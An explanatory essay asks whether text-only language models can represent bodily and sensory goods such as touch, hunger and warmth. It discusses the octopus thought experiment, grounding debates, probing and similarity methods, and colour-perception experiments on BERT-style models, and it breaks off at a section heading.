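# Can text-only learners represent embodied, sensory and bodily goods?

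## What would it mean for a text-only learner to represent a bodily good?

A text-only learner is a computer system trained only on written language, with no images, sound, sensors or body. The language models behind the first mass-market chatbots were text-only learners, or close to it. A bodily good is something good for a person that involves the senses or the body, such as touch, food, movement or the physical presence of other people. Philosophers have long asked how much of a sensory world a reader could recover from text alone. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) pose this question through a story in which an expedition lands on a distant planet whose inhabitants are long gone, and has to work out how they perceived things using only their huge archive of text. A text-only learner is in the same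 position with respect to humans.

Take a hug between two old friends at a railway station. A learner that has processed a great deal of writing about such hugs might have any of five things:

- The facts: two people put their arms round each other, usually for a few seconds, and friends do it when they meet or part.
- Its similarity to other experiences: a hug is more like an arm round the shoulders than like a handshake, and more like either than like biting into an apple. The pattern of such similarities within one sense is that sense's perceptual structure.
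- Its valence, meaning how good or bad people judge it to be. A hug from a friend scores high and the same hug from a stranger on a train scores low.
- Its weight, meaning how much of one good the learner would give up for a unit of another. Is the hug worth a two-hour journey when a video call costs nothing?
- The experience itself: the pressure, the warmth, the smell of a wet coat. Knowledge that comes from having had an experience goes by the name of acquaintance.

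One of these can be present without the others. A newborn in its mother's arms presumably feels something but knows none of the facts. A woman who rates both a dinner with friends and a pay rise eight out of ten has reported the valence of each but not its weight, because the scores don't show whether she would skip the dinner for an evening of paid overtime. Her choice would also depend on how many such dinners she had already had that month, which a single score leaves out.

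*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes language models as having the facts without the experience. They learn from text how to talk about quenching thirst or the relief of sitting down, but have never been thirsty or tired. The *Primer* concludes that they are at a disadvantage with the deeper meanings of words. How much that matters in practice depends on whether lacking the experience causes other failures. If a model could get the facts, similarities, valence and weight right anyway, its lack of acquaintance would be of only philosophical interest. The following sections test facts, similarities, valence, weight and acquaintance in turn.

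### How a model learns by predicting text

A language model learns by predicting the next word. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for newcomers, stresses that this takes no human labelling, because the text already contains each word and the words before it. Suppose the training text contains "She bit into the lemon and winced". Given everything up to "and", the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "winced". A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

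*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) partly explains, mathematically, why learning to predict the next token should put anything about lemons into a model. The explanation uses a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 if it never does, minus the column's average. In an idealised model, where training can place words and contexts anywhere, learning to predict arranges the words along the table's main axes of variation (given by its singular value decomposition), even though training never builds the table.

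Their toy corpus shows the effect. It consists of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as growing roots or hunting in groups. Although nobody had labelled anything as a plant or a mammal, the strongest axis separated plants from animals, and the next strongest separated mammals from other animals.

In the same way, "lemon" and "lime" should end up close together, since both follow "a slice of" and "the juice of half a". But if two sensations feel quite different and people write about them in the same contexts, their rows in the table are the same, and training on prediction does not push them apart.

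This doesn't settle whether the resulting pattern is about lemons or only about the word "lemon". That is the problem of grounding, the connection between a word or internal state and the thing or experience it is about. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott compares the problem to learning a foreign language from a dictionary written in that language. The next section covers the octopus test, an argument based on this difficulty.

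### What counts as an internal representation

As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. In machine learning almost any such list passes for a "representation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a higher bar. On his account an internal state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

1. R carries information about z.
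2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

"Information" here is mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H is entropy, the average surprise at a variable's value. If knowing z makes R no less surprising, the two carry no information about each other. The other conditions matter because a thing can carry information about something without representing it. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the city's layout and also about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. The map represents the streets to somebody who navigates by it, but not the ink, because nothing the person does with the map depends on what ink the factory had.

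The best-known case in a text-like learner is a small GPT-style model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts were bare sequences of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. Yetman reports that the model made legal moves up to 99.99% of the time. When the experimenters retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, its moves in ordinary games were still legal 99.98% of the time, which a memorised list of positions could hardly explain. The model had formed an internal record of the board, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that changing that record affected the model's play.

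So at least one system has clearly recovered a hidden structure from strings of symbols and used it. But an Othello board is pure structure, and Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The corresponding finding for a hug would be a state inside the model that tracks, for example, how welcome the hug is. If a researcher altered that state, the model's advice would change in a sensible way.

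### Comparing similarities

Researchers who want to know what a model has learned about a sense rely mostly on two tools. One, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience, where nobody knows which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, let alone to which unit in a computer model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain how to compare two systems without matching their parts. Researchers measure how dissimilar every pair of items is within each system, enter the results in a table for that system, and then correlate the two tables.

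The entries can come from brain activity, a hidden layer of a network, or people's judgments. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend comparing only the rank order of the entries, because there is usually no reason to expect two systems' scales to be linearly related.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose people and a model each rate how similar three foods taste to one another, from 0 to 1. (Similarities work as well as dissimilarities, but the order is reversed.)

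| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| lemon and lime | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| lemon and bread | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| lime and bread | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both columns put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The model has never tasted anything, so its text evidently carried enough information to order these pairs as people do. Three pairs are thin evidence, though, because a random order would match one time in six. Real experiments use more items. For taste, Marjieh and colleagues used all 45 pairs of ten flavours, including salt, sugar, quinine and monosodium glutamate. They prompted GPT models to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, with three human ratings as examples, then averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

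A model could still get a perfect score without any information about flavour. If it knew only that lemons and limes are citrus fruits and that bread is baked, it would produce the same order. A better test would use lemon, vinegar and banana, because lemon tastes more like vinegar but is a fruit like banana. The table also doesn't show what each food tastes like, since its numbers would be the same if lemon and lime were sweet and bread were sour. It doesn't show valence or weight either, since a person who loathes citrus and a person who eats it daily could fill in identical tables.

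The method can also miss a match that exists. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that networks with functionally equivalent internal codes can yield different similarity tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks computing the same hard function scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the structure being tested for.

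### Linear probes

The other tool looks for a single quantity inside the model. Suppose people have scored 1,000 foods for sweetness. A researcher runs each food's name through the model, records the activations h₁, h₂, …, h_d at some layer, and fits a weighted sum:

predicted sweetness = b + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_d h_d

The researcher keeps the model fixed and fits only b and the coefficients c on, say, 800 of the foods, then checks the predictions on the other 200. The held-out foods are essential because, with thousands of activations and only 800 foods, the sum could fit any list of scores, even a shuffled one.

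Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model. He describes Hewitt and Liang's remedy, a control task, which is to retrain the probe on random labels and subtract that score from its score on the real ones. There is good reason to keep the probe simple, because linear probes tend to score much higher on the real labels than on the random ones, while more elaborate probes often score well on both, apparently by memorising.

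Even a simple probe can succeed on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed a network points defined by two hidden coordinates and tried to read the coordinates back. With random parameters, a probe recovered them almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the two coordinates could explain. The share was about 0.2 for wide random networks and about 0.99 for a network trained on the task with a penalty on large parameters. Pretrained vision models fell in between. The paper did not test language models, but its mathematical argument covers any sufficiently rich set of features, so a probe result for sweetness or warmth means little without an untrained network to compare it with.

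*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats a successful probe as correlational evidence, because the model may not depend on the property that the probe decodes. The probe therefore bears on only the first of Yetman's four conditions. To establish the other three, a researcher has to change the model's internal state and observe its behaviour, as in the Othello work.

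### Why the distinction matters in practice

Suppose a city asks an AI system to plan care for old people who live alone. The city can afford either a daily visit or a fall alarm and a weekly video call. There are written records of falls, prescriptions and response times, but few of shared lunches or a hand on the arm. The system might state every relevant fact about touch and company, and rate both as very pleasant, but still give them almost no weight in its plan. A test of facts or valence would not catch that mistake. The general worry is that a system which shapes human lives by values learned from text might neglect what people feel but rarely write about.

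The way developers train such systems gives some support to this. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers first train a model only to continue text correctly, then steer it with a reward based on the preferences people demonstrate. The paper criticizes research on this second step for rarely trying to define values. Neither step specifically measures how much a hug is worth. Evidence also suggests that text covers the senses unevenly. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) finds that models of word use approximate human knowledge of how things look more closely than knowledge of how they taste or smell, which is harder to put into words.

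But the worry is easy to overstate. People write constantly about food, illness and missing one another, and they also describe their regrets and the trade-offs they made, which is fairly direct evidence of how much these goods weigh. The danger is more plausible for goods that people don't mention while they have them. Few people, for example, record that they walked to the shop without pain. How often a good appears in writing is therefore a poor guide to its weight, and whether models correct for this needs to be tested.

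Today's leading models are not text-only learners, since they also take in images and often sound. For them, the text-only learner is a limiting case that helps show how much words alone contribute. For some senses, though, these models are close to text-only. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, observes that AI has advanced mainly in text, vision and audio. He calls smell and taste understudied, and his account of touch is largely about sensors still in development. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, identify another gap in interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, including hunger, fatigue and the comfort of being warm. These gaps are partly explained by the resources that different kinds of data require. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) contrasts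 text, which is compressed, abundant and easy to scale, with bodily experience, which is continuous and takes more resources to process. Beyond how a hug or a meal looks and sounds, most of the information current models have about it still comes from what people have written.

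## Does the octopus test show that meaning cannot be learned from text?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces the dictionary comparison in the previous section to him. His learner knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, so looking up one string of shapes leads only to more strings. Harnad proposed tying some symbols to sensory representations, such as the shape that an apple projects onto the eye and the features that distinguish apples from other fruit.

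Ten years earlier, the philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes. To people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in the room understands it.

Searle assumed that a machine could manipulate symbols well enough to pass for a speaker. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) doubted that a machine could do even this if it had learned from text alone.

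### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i. The listener does this using the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. Suppose a woman says "I'm cold" to a friend sitting by an open window. The conventional meaning is that she feels cold. Her intent is probably to get him to shut the window, which he works out from the sentence, the draught and what he knows of her.

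In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

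The octopus handles small talk well, because B's past remarks are a good guide to what B would say about another long evening. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B used to answer with praise, so it sends praise. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller attribute this to how A interprets the reply, since she assumes it comes from a person with something to say.

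Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear.

Bender and Koller also give an example without islands or conversation, in which a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. A tester then asks it for the output of a program. The meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs, and Bender and Koller argue that code alone contains no information about how to execute it. In a related example, a learner receives a large amount of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are unfair, but argue that the unfairness comes from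 what is missing from the training data.

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model trains on form alone.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will sooner or later give itself away.

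Specialists still disagreed after the octopus test. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in a 2022 survey of the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Did the octopus have to fail?

Bender and Koller described the bear and the sticks to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and asked what to do. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist starts to give advice, and one of the five completions recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. GPT-2 also failed at small sums. Its continuations of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six, ten and five. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do this arithmetic task.

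Bender and Koller were wrong about addition. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) points to later work in which language models learned to add integers. He argues that the prediction failed because it neglected inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. The octopus could likewise consider many theories of what the islanders are talking about and keep the simplest one that fits their messages. Guerzhoy compares it to the early astronomers, who developed a theory of how the stars move by watching them, though they could not touch them.

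Later models have also handled practical requests. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult, and chatbots now answer them routinely. This is weaker evidence than the sums, because current chatbots learn from images and people's ratings of their answers as well as from text, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data contain more than form. The web also has plenty of advice about bears and, by now, plenty of discussion of this thought experiment.

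Still, the octopus now looks like a poor model of a learner that has read a library's worth of text. It fails because it learned nothing about bears from the messages on the cable. Someone who had never seen a bear but had read a leaflet on bear safety could have given A some help.

Bender still holds her original view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and say that the reader supplies the meaning. This explains well why A accepts vague praise. It works less well for detailed instructions, because a badly designed catapult won't throw coconuts, however generously A interprets the instructions.

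Bender and Koller anticipated a similar difficulty with translation. They allowed that their conclusion would be in doubt if a model trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched translations. But they added that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If the same response can be given for every task a model masters, the claim that models lack meaning is of little use for predicting what they will get wrong.

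### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word gets its meaning from the objects it picks out. "Justice" has no discernible object and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms have meaning. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to a particular kind of object. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that exist only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps. On this view, something is a stamp roughly because a person pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", which philosophers call its conceptual role. Similarly, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration can't say what force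 ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them.

Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, and they say that intents can concern abstract or hypothetical worlds. Their definition therefore covers conversations about justice or perpetual motion, so some of these examples don't count against it. The rival account of concepts is a more serious challenge. If relations among concepts make up much of meaning, and text reflects those relations, then a text-only learner can acquire much of meaning.

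How much of a word's meaning a text-only learner can acquire depends on the word. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, like colour and valence, as an optional part of a conceptual role that is relevant to some concepts and not to others. They also accept that the octopus lacks parts of the role of "coconut", such as its physical appearance. "Warm" is much more like "coconut" than "postage stamp". A reader can learn that warm lies between tepid and hot, that coats and stoves make people warm, and that warmth makes them drowsy. But a large part of what people know about warmth is how it feels. By Piantadosi and Hill's own standard, a text-only learner would therefore have only a partial concept of "warm".

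They compare this to the history of "water". People had a good concept of water before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry enriched that concept. A sensor might enrich a model's concept of "warm" in the same way. Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether it has the right relations in the first place, and Piantadosi and Hill cite work on colour, which the next section covers, as encouraging evidence.

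### Is text only form?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the claim that a language model receives nothing but form. They start with two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a logic student called Luke, who has read one short and mistaken article, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved incompleteness.

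Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. When he uses the name, he still refers to Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of it traces back to Peano through a chain of speakers and writers. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that what a word refers to depends largely on things outside the speaker's head. In a well-known argument for it, Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a substance that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet they were talking about different substances.

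Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. When such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, so the word "beech" must still refer to beeches when that person uses it. It does so partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The strings in the training data have histories that connect them to Peano, beeches and apples. Those histories may be enough to make the model's words refer, even if the model has no access to them. They illustrate this with Izzy, who is raised from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to hold sensible conversations, most people would accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

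Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model's words inherit their reference in this way only if the model counts as part of the community. That may require some implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models can have one. The example of Izzy also makes the case look easier than it is, because he is human and readers will assume that he means what he types.

Mandelkern and Linzen also address a different question from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a system's words stand in the relation that connects words to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether the system can learn that relation. Luke's case shows that these questions can have different answers. If reference requires as little as his case suggests, a model's word "hungry" might refer to hunger even if everything the model predicted about hungry people were false.

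### How much can form reveal?

The octopus argument's central claim is that form does not carry enough information. Bender and Koller support it partly with evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Toddlers learn new words best when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. These findings are about what children need, but a language model sees far more words than a child hears, and it might extract from that quantity what a child gets from an adult pointing at things.

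Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant. People constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that the octopus must either grasp meaning or memorise. The Othello model in the previous section kept making legal moves in games it could not have memorised, because it had recovered the hidden board. Piantadosi and Hill give the similar example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contains no zinc ions, but its predictions often leave room for one in exactly the right place. They argue that text can be evidence in the same way, because human thought produced it.

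The Java example has a related weakness. Public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return, such as that add(2, 3) equals 5. Bender and Koller accept that these tests carry information about what programs do, but say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. That isn't obviously true, because a model trained to predict the next symbol is penalised more for predicting 6 than 5 at the end of that line, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is.

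In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed mathematically how much a learner can get from such clues, which they call assertions. An assertion is a piece of text that gives indirect evidence of what expressions mean, for instance by stating that two of them are equal. The learner must assign each expression an internal representation that preserves relations such as having the same value. Assertions are sufficient for this in a strongly transparent language, where an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic. They may not be sufficient when an expression's value depends on context. For example, the value of "x + 3" depends on what the program has done to x, and whether "I'm hungry" is true depends on who is speaking and when they last ate.

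*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) summarises a proof that, for some context-dependent languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not always determine whether two expressions mean the same thing. Merrill and colleagues suggest that programming languages and human languages are probably too context-dependent for their meanings to be fully recovered from text.

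Experiments with real models are consistent with this. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), researchers trained models from scratch only on expressions in a simple logical language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently compare and evaluate the expressions. Their performance fell substantially when the researchers removed only the transparency.

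The impossibility result sets a very high bar, though, because it demands exact recovery in every case. A later theorem gives more hope. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen ask whether the probabilities of sentences reveal which sentences entail which others. They assume Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and do not waste words. For two sentences x and y, they compute

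g(x, y) = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)]

Here p(xy) is the probability of a text in which y follows x, and p(x$) is the probability of a text that ends after x. The first term measures how readily speakers add y after x rather than stopping, and the second measures how readily they repeat y. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, so saying it is exactly as redundant as repeating it, and g is zero. They prove that g is zero only in that case.

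In an example with invented numbers, x is "The soup is scalding" and y is "The soup is hot". After saying x, speakers add y once for every 1,000 times they stop, and after saying y, they repeat it at the same rate. The two terms cancel, so g is zero and a learner could infer that scalding soup is hot. If x is instead "The soup is red", y adds information, and speakers might add it once for every 20 times they stop. Then g is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9, and x does not entail y.

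The proof assumes that the model has exactly the right probabilities and that speakers are never redundant. Real people repeat themselves to explain, reassure and persuade. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also prove a result with a much weaker assumption, that any two candidate systems of meaning would give some text different probabilities. Under that assumption, the probabilities encode every semantic relation, but the proof gives no method for extracting those relations.

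To conclude from the test that semantics is learnable in principle, one must accept that judging entailment captures all of semantics, as *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) explains. That is hard to accept for bodily words. The test could teach a learner that scalding soup is hot and that a starving man is hungry, but someone who had never felt heat or hunger could also know these relations between sentences. Form therefore carries far more meaning than the octopus story suggests, but the formal results do not show that it carries all of it.

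### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière put Harnad's question to language models, which compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, where older systems used symbols. They call the result the vector grounding problem. Researchers have used "grounding" for at least five connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them. The internal representation of a word might connect to:

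- a thing in the world (referential grounding);
- sensory or motor representations (sensorimotor grounding);
- other words (relational grounding);
- what a conversation partner understands by the word (communicative grounding);
- a store of facts (epistemic grounding).

They argue that only the connection to the world addresses Harnad's problem. Harnad himself proposed a sensorimotor solution, but tying the word "dog" to an inner image of a dog connects one representation to another, and something still has to make the image about dogs.

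In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps indirectly. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept that state because it carried the information. They think text satisfies the first condition because the people who write it live in the world. For example, parents write about testing a baby's bath with an elbow because water can scald. For the second condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots accurate and helpful. If a state that tracks bath temperature survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give correct advice about baths, then on their account it is about bath temperature.

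They conclude that a system's states can refer without either a body or images, and that adding these does not guarantee reference. A model that takes in images may have learned only patterns of pixels. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot body gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

However, Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument does not fully apply to text-only learners, because fine-tuning often relies on people's judgments of a model's answers, which are a signal beyond the text itself. They are more tentative about models that only predict text. They think prediction may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games, but hunger is not such a domain.

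Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem but considers it still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different concern, that models might be just as successful without referring to anything, in which case their success would be poor evidence that they refer to things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that even if a model's states refer, they may not match human concepts. A model might have a state that tracks whatever leads people to write "cosy". That state would overlap with warmth but also include candles, small rooms and December.

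### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem and get round it instead, by using text that human authors have already connected to the world. Their mathematical framework compares two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, or can prompt a model and interpret the output. If h is the person's situation, including what they know and want to know, the model's answer is sound when

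P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Every claim in the answer must be one that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from reliable writing. A hallucination is a claim that fails this test. In the framework, people can also learn about the world directly through experience, such as by seeing that snow is white, but the model cannot.

This definition is awkward for bodily goods because an answer can be sound and still be false if the written record is wrong. Suppose generations of writers had understated how much old people miss being touched. A model that repeated their claims would still count as sound, but a nurse who had read the same books might notice the mistake within a week of starting work.

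Floridi and colleagues agree with Mandelkern and Linzen on most of the facts, including that any connection a model has to the world runs through the people who wrote its training data. Mandelkern and Linzen think this inherited connection may be enough for reference, as it is for most people's use of "Peano" or "beech", but Floridi and colleagues regard a model's apparent competence as derivative and advise against crediting it with understanding. This disagreement matters less to what a model will get right about a hug than the quality of what the model has inherited.

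### What this means for "warm" and "hungry"

The octopus argument is most convincing about particular things the learner has no access to. An octopus that has only received telegraph signals could not point to the coconut in a row of objects. A text-only learner can't tell whether a room is warm unless somebody describes it. The same is true of a person at the other end of a telephone line, who still knows what "warm" means.

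Beyond that, the argument runs together three different failures:

- Failure to refer: the model's word "warm" is not about warmth, any more than the ants' pattern was about Peano.
- Failure to feel: the model has never been warm.
- Failure to predict: the model is wrong about what warmth does for people. It might expect somebody who has just walked in from the snow to find a room at 18°C chilly.

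Knowing what a sensation feels like is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its effects. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can refer to the pain and predict quite accurately how patients will describe it. A man who shops straight after a large lunch may still buy too little for dinner, even though he knows what hunger feels like.

The replies to Bender and Koller deal mostly with reference and with the structure of concepts. None of them shows that a learner could come to feel hungry by reading. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses the senses in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that a being with no senses could in principle think, although there would be significant limits on what it could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not show that they can't think, but he does not claim that they do. Sensations such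 as warmth and hunger are obvious candidates for what a being without senses could not think about. A later section covers whether a being that has never felt them could still know what they are worth, and the thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has never seen colour.

Bender and Koller argued that the octopus will give bad advice about catapults because it doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. They inferred a failure to predict from a failure to refer. The record since 2020 gives little support to that inference, and equally little to inferring bad predictions from a lack of feeling alone, so each kind of failure needs its own evidence. Quigley and Maynard (2026) similarly argue in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that a system could pass a test of whether its words pick out the right objects and fail a test of whether it draws the right inferences.

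One of their examples is an agent in a simple grid world that interprets individual words accurately but misinterprets a combination of them that was left out of its training. Similarly, a model might describe hunger and illness accurately on their own but be wrong about a person who has eaten nothing for two days because of the flu and feels sick at the smell of soup. A good test of how well a model represents hunger would include such cases.

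## How much of colour, sound and taste can be recovered from words?

Colour is convenient for testing what text can convey, because scientists have measured how different colours look from one another to people. CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives every colour coordinates for its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two points roughly tracks how different the colours look. Under controlled conditions, people can just notice a distance of about 2.3. If a text-only learner has picked up the structure of colour, its internal vectors for "red", "orange" and "green" should be arranged similarly to those colours in CIELAB.

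### The colour chip experiment

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for this arrangement in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that are now several generations old. They took their human data from a survey in which 51 Americans gave one-word names to 330 colour chips. The participants used 122 words, and the researchers kept the 18 most common, including "red", "pink", "turquoise" and "maroon". To get a model's vector for a word, they gave the model the word alone, in sentences from the web, or in simple made-up sentences such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations.

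Their first test was representational similarity analysis. They located each word at the average CIELAB position of the chips that people had called by that name, and turned the distance d between two words into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

A distance of 20 gives a similarity of 0.67, a distance of 50 gives 0.08, and a distance of 100 gives practically zero. The formula is based on the assumption that two colours beyond a certain distance look completely different, so moving them further apart doesn't make them any less similar.

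The score was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. BERT's best layer reached 0.26 with sentences from the web and 0.24 with the made-up ones. A tau of 0.26 means that the model's ranking of which of two pairs of colours is more alike matches CIELAB's about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. RoBERTa reached 0.33 with words in isolation, but scores in that set-up varied so much between layers that the figure may be partly luck.

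In the second test, a linear probe predicted a chip's three coordinates. A language model has no vector for a chip, so Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each. They scored the probe by the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explained on held-out chips, minus its score with the coordinates shuffled among the chips. BERT scored about 0.73 to 0.76.

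### Why did simple word counts do nearly as well?

Abdou and colleagues also tested simple vectors made by counting how often other words occur within one, two or three places of each colour word in web text, and adjusting for how common those words are. These vectors scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the linear test, almost as high as BERT. On the similarity test they scored only 0.11 to 0.17, and just one of the three versions was significantly above zero.

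One explanation for the near tie is that how colours relate to each other is easy to recover from text. "Red" and "orange" both appear near "sunset" and "autumn", and a program can detect this by counting words that occur together.

But the linear test may also be too easy. Suppose 30 people call a chip "green" and 21 call it "blue". The chip's vector is then 30/51 of the vector for "green" plus 21/51 of the vector for "blue". A probe that has learned where greens and blues generally lie will put the chip between them, slightly nearer green, and will probably be about right. It could do this even if the vectors for "green" and "blue" were random lists of numbers, because the information about the chip's position comes from how people divided their votes. With only 18 words and hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can generally send each word to any chosen point. Shuffling the coordinates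 doesn't expose the problem, since it would ruin the score for random vectors too. A score of 0.75 may therefore depend more on how the 51 people named the chips than on what BERT learned.

The similarity test is more informative because it compares the words' own vectors. BERT beat the counts on this test, and larger versions of BERT beat the smallest, whose best score was about 0.08. Text evidently carries some of the structure of colour, and better models extract more of it, but the agreement was modest.

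Colour words that occur in many different contexts matched CIELAB more closely than those that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army". Sentences that state a colour outright, like "the banana is yellow", gave no detectable advantage. Warm colours did better than cool ones on the linear test. Abdou and colleagues suggest that this is because people more often need to talk about warm-coloured things, while blues and greens tend to be in the background.

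### Less obvious colour names

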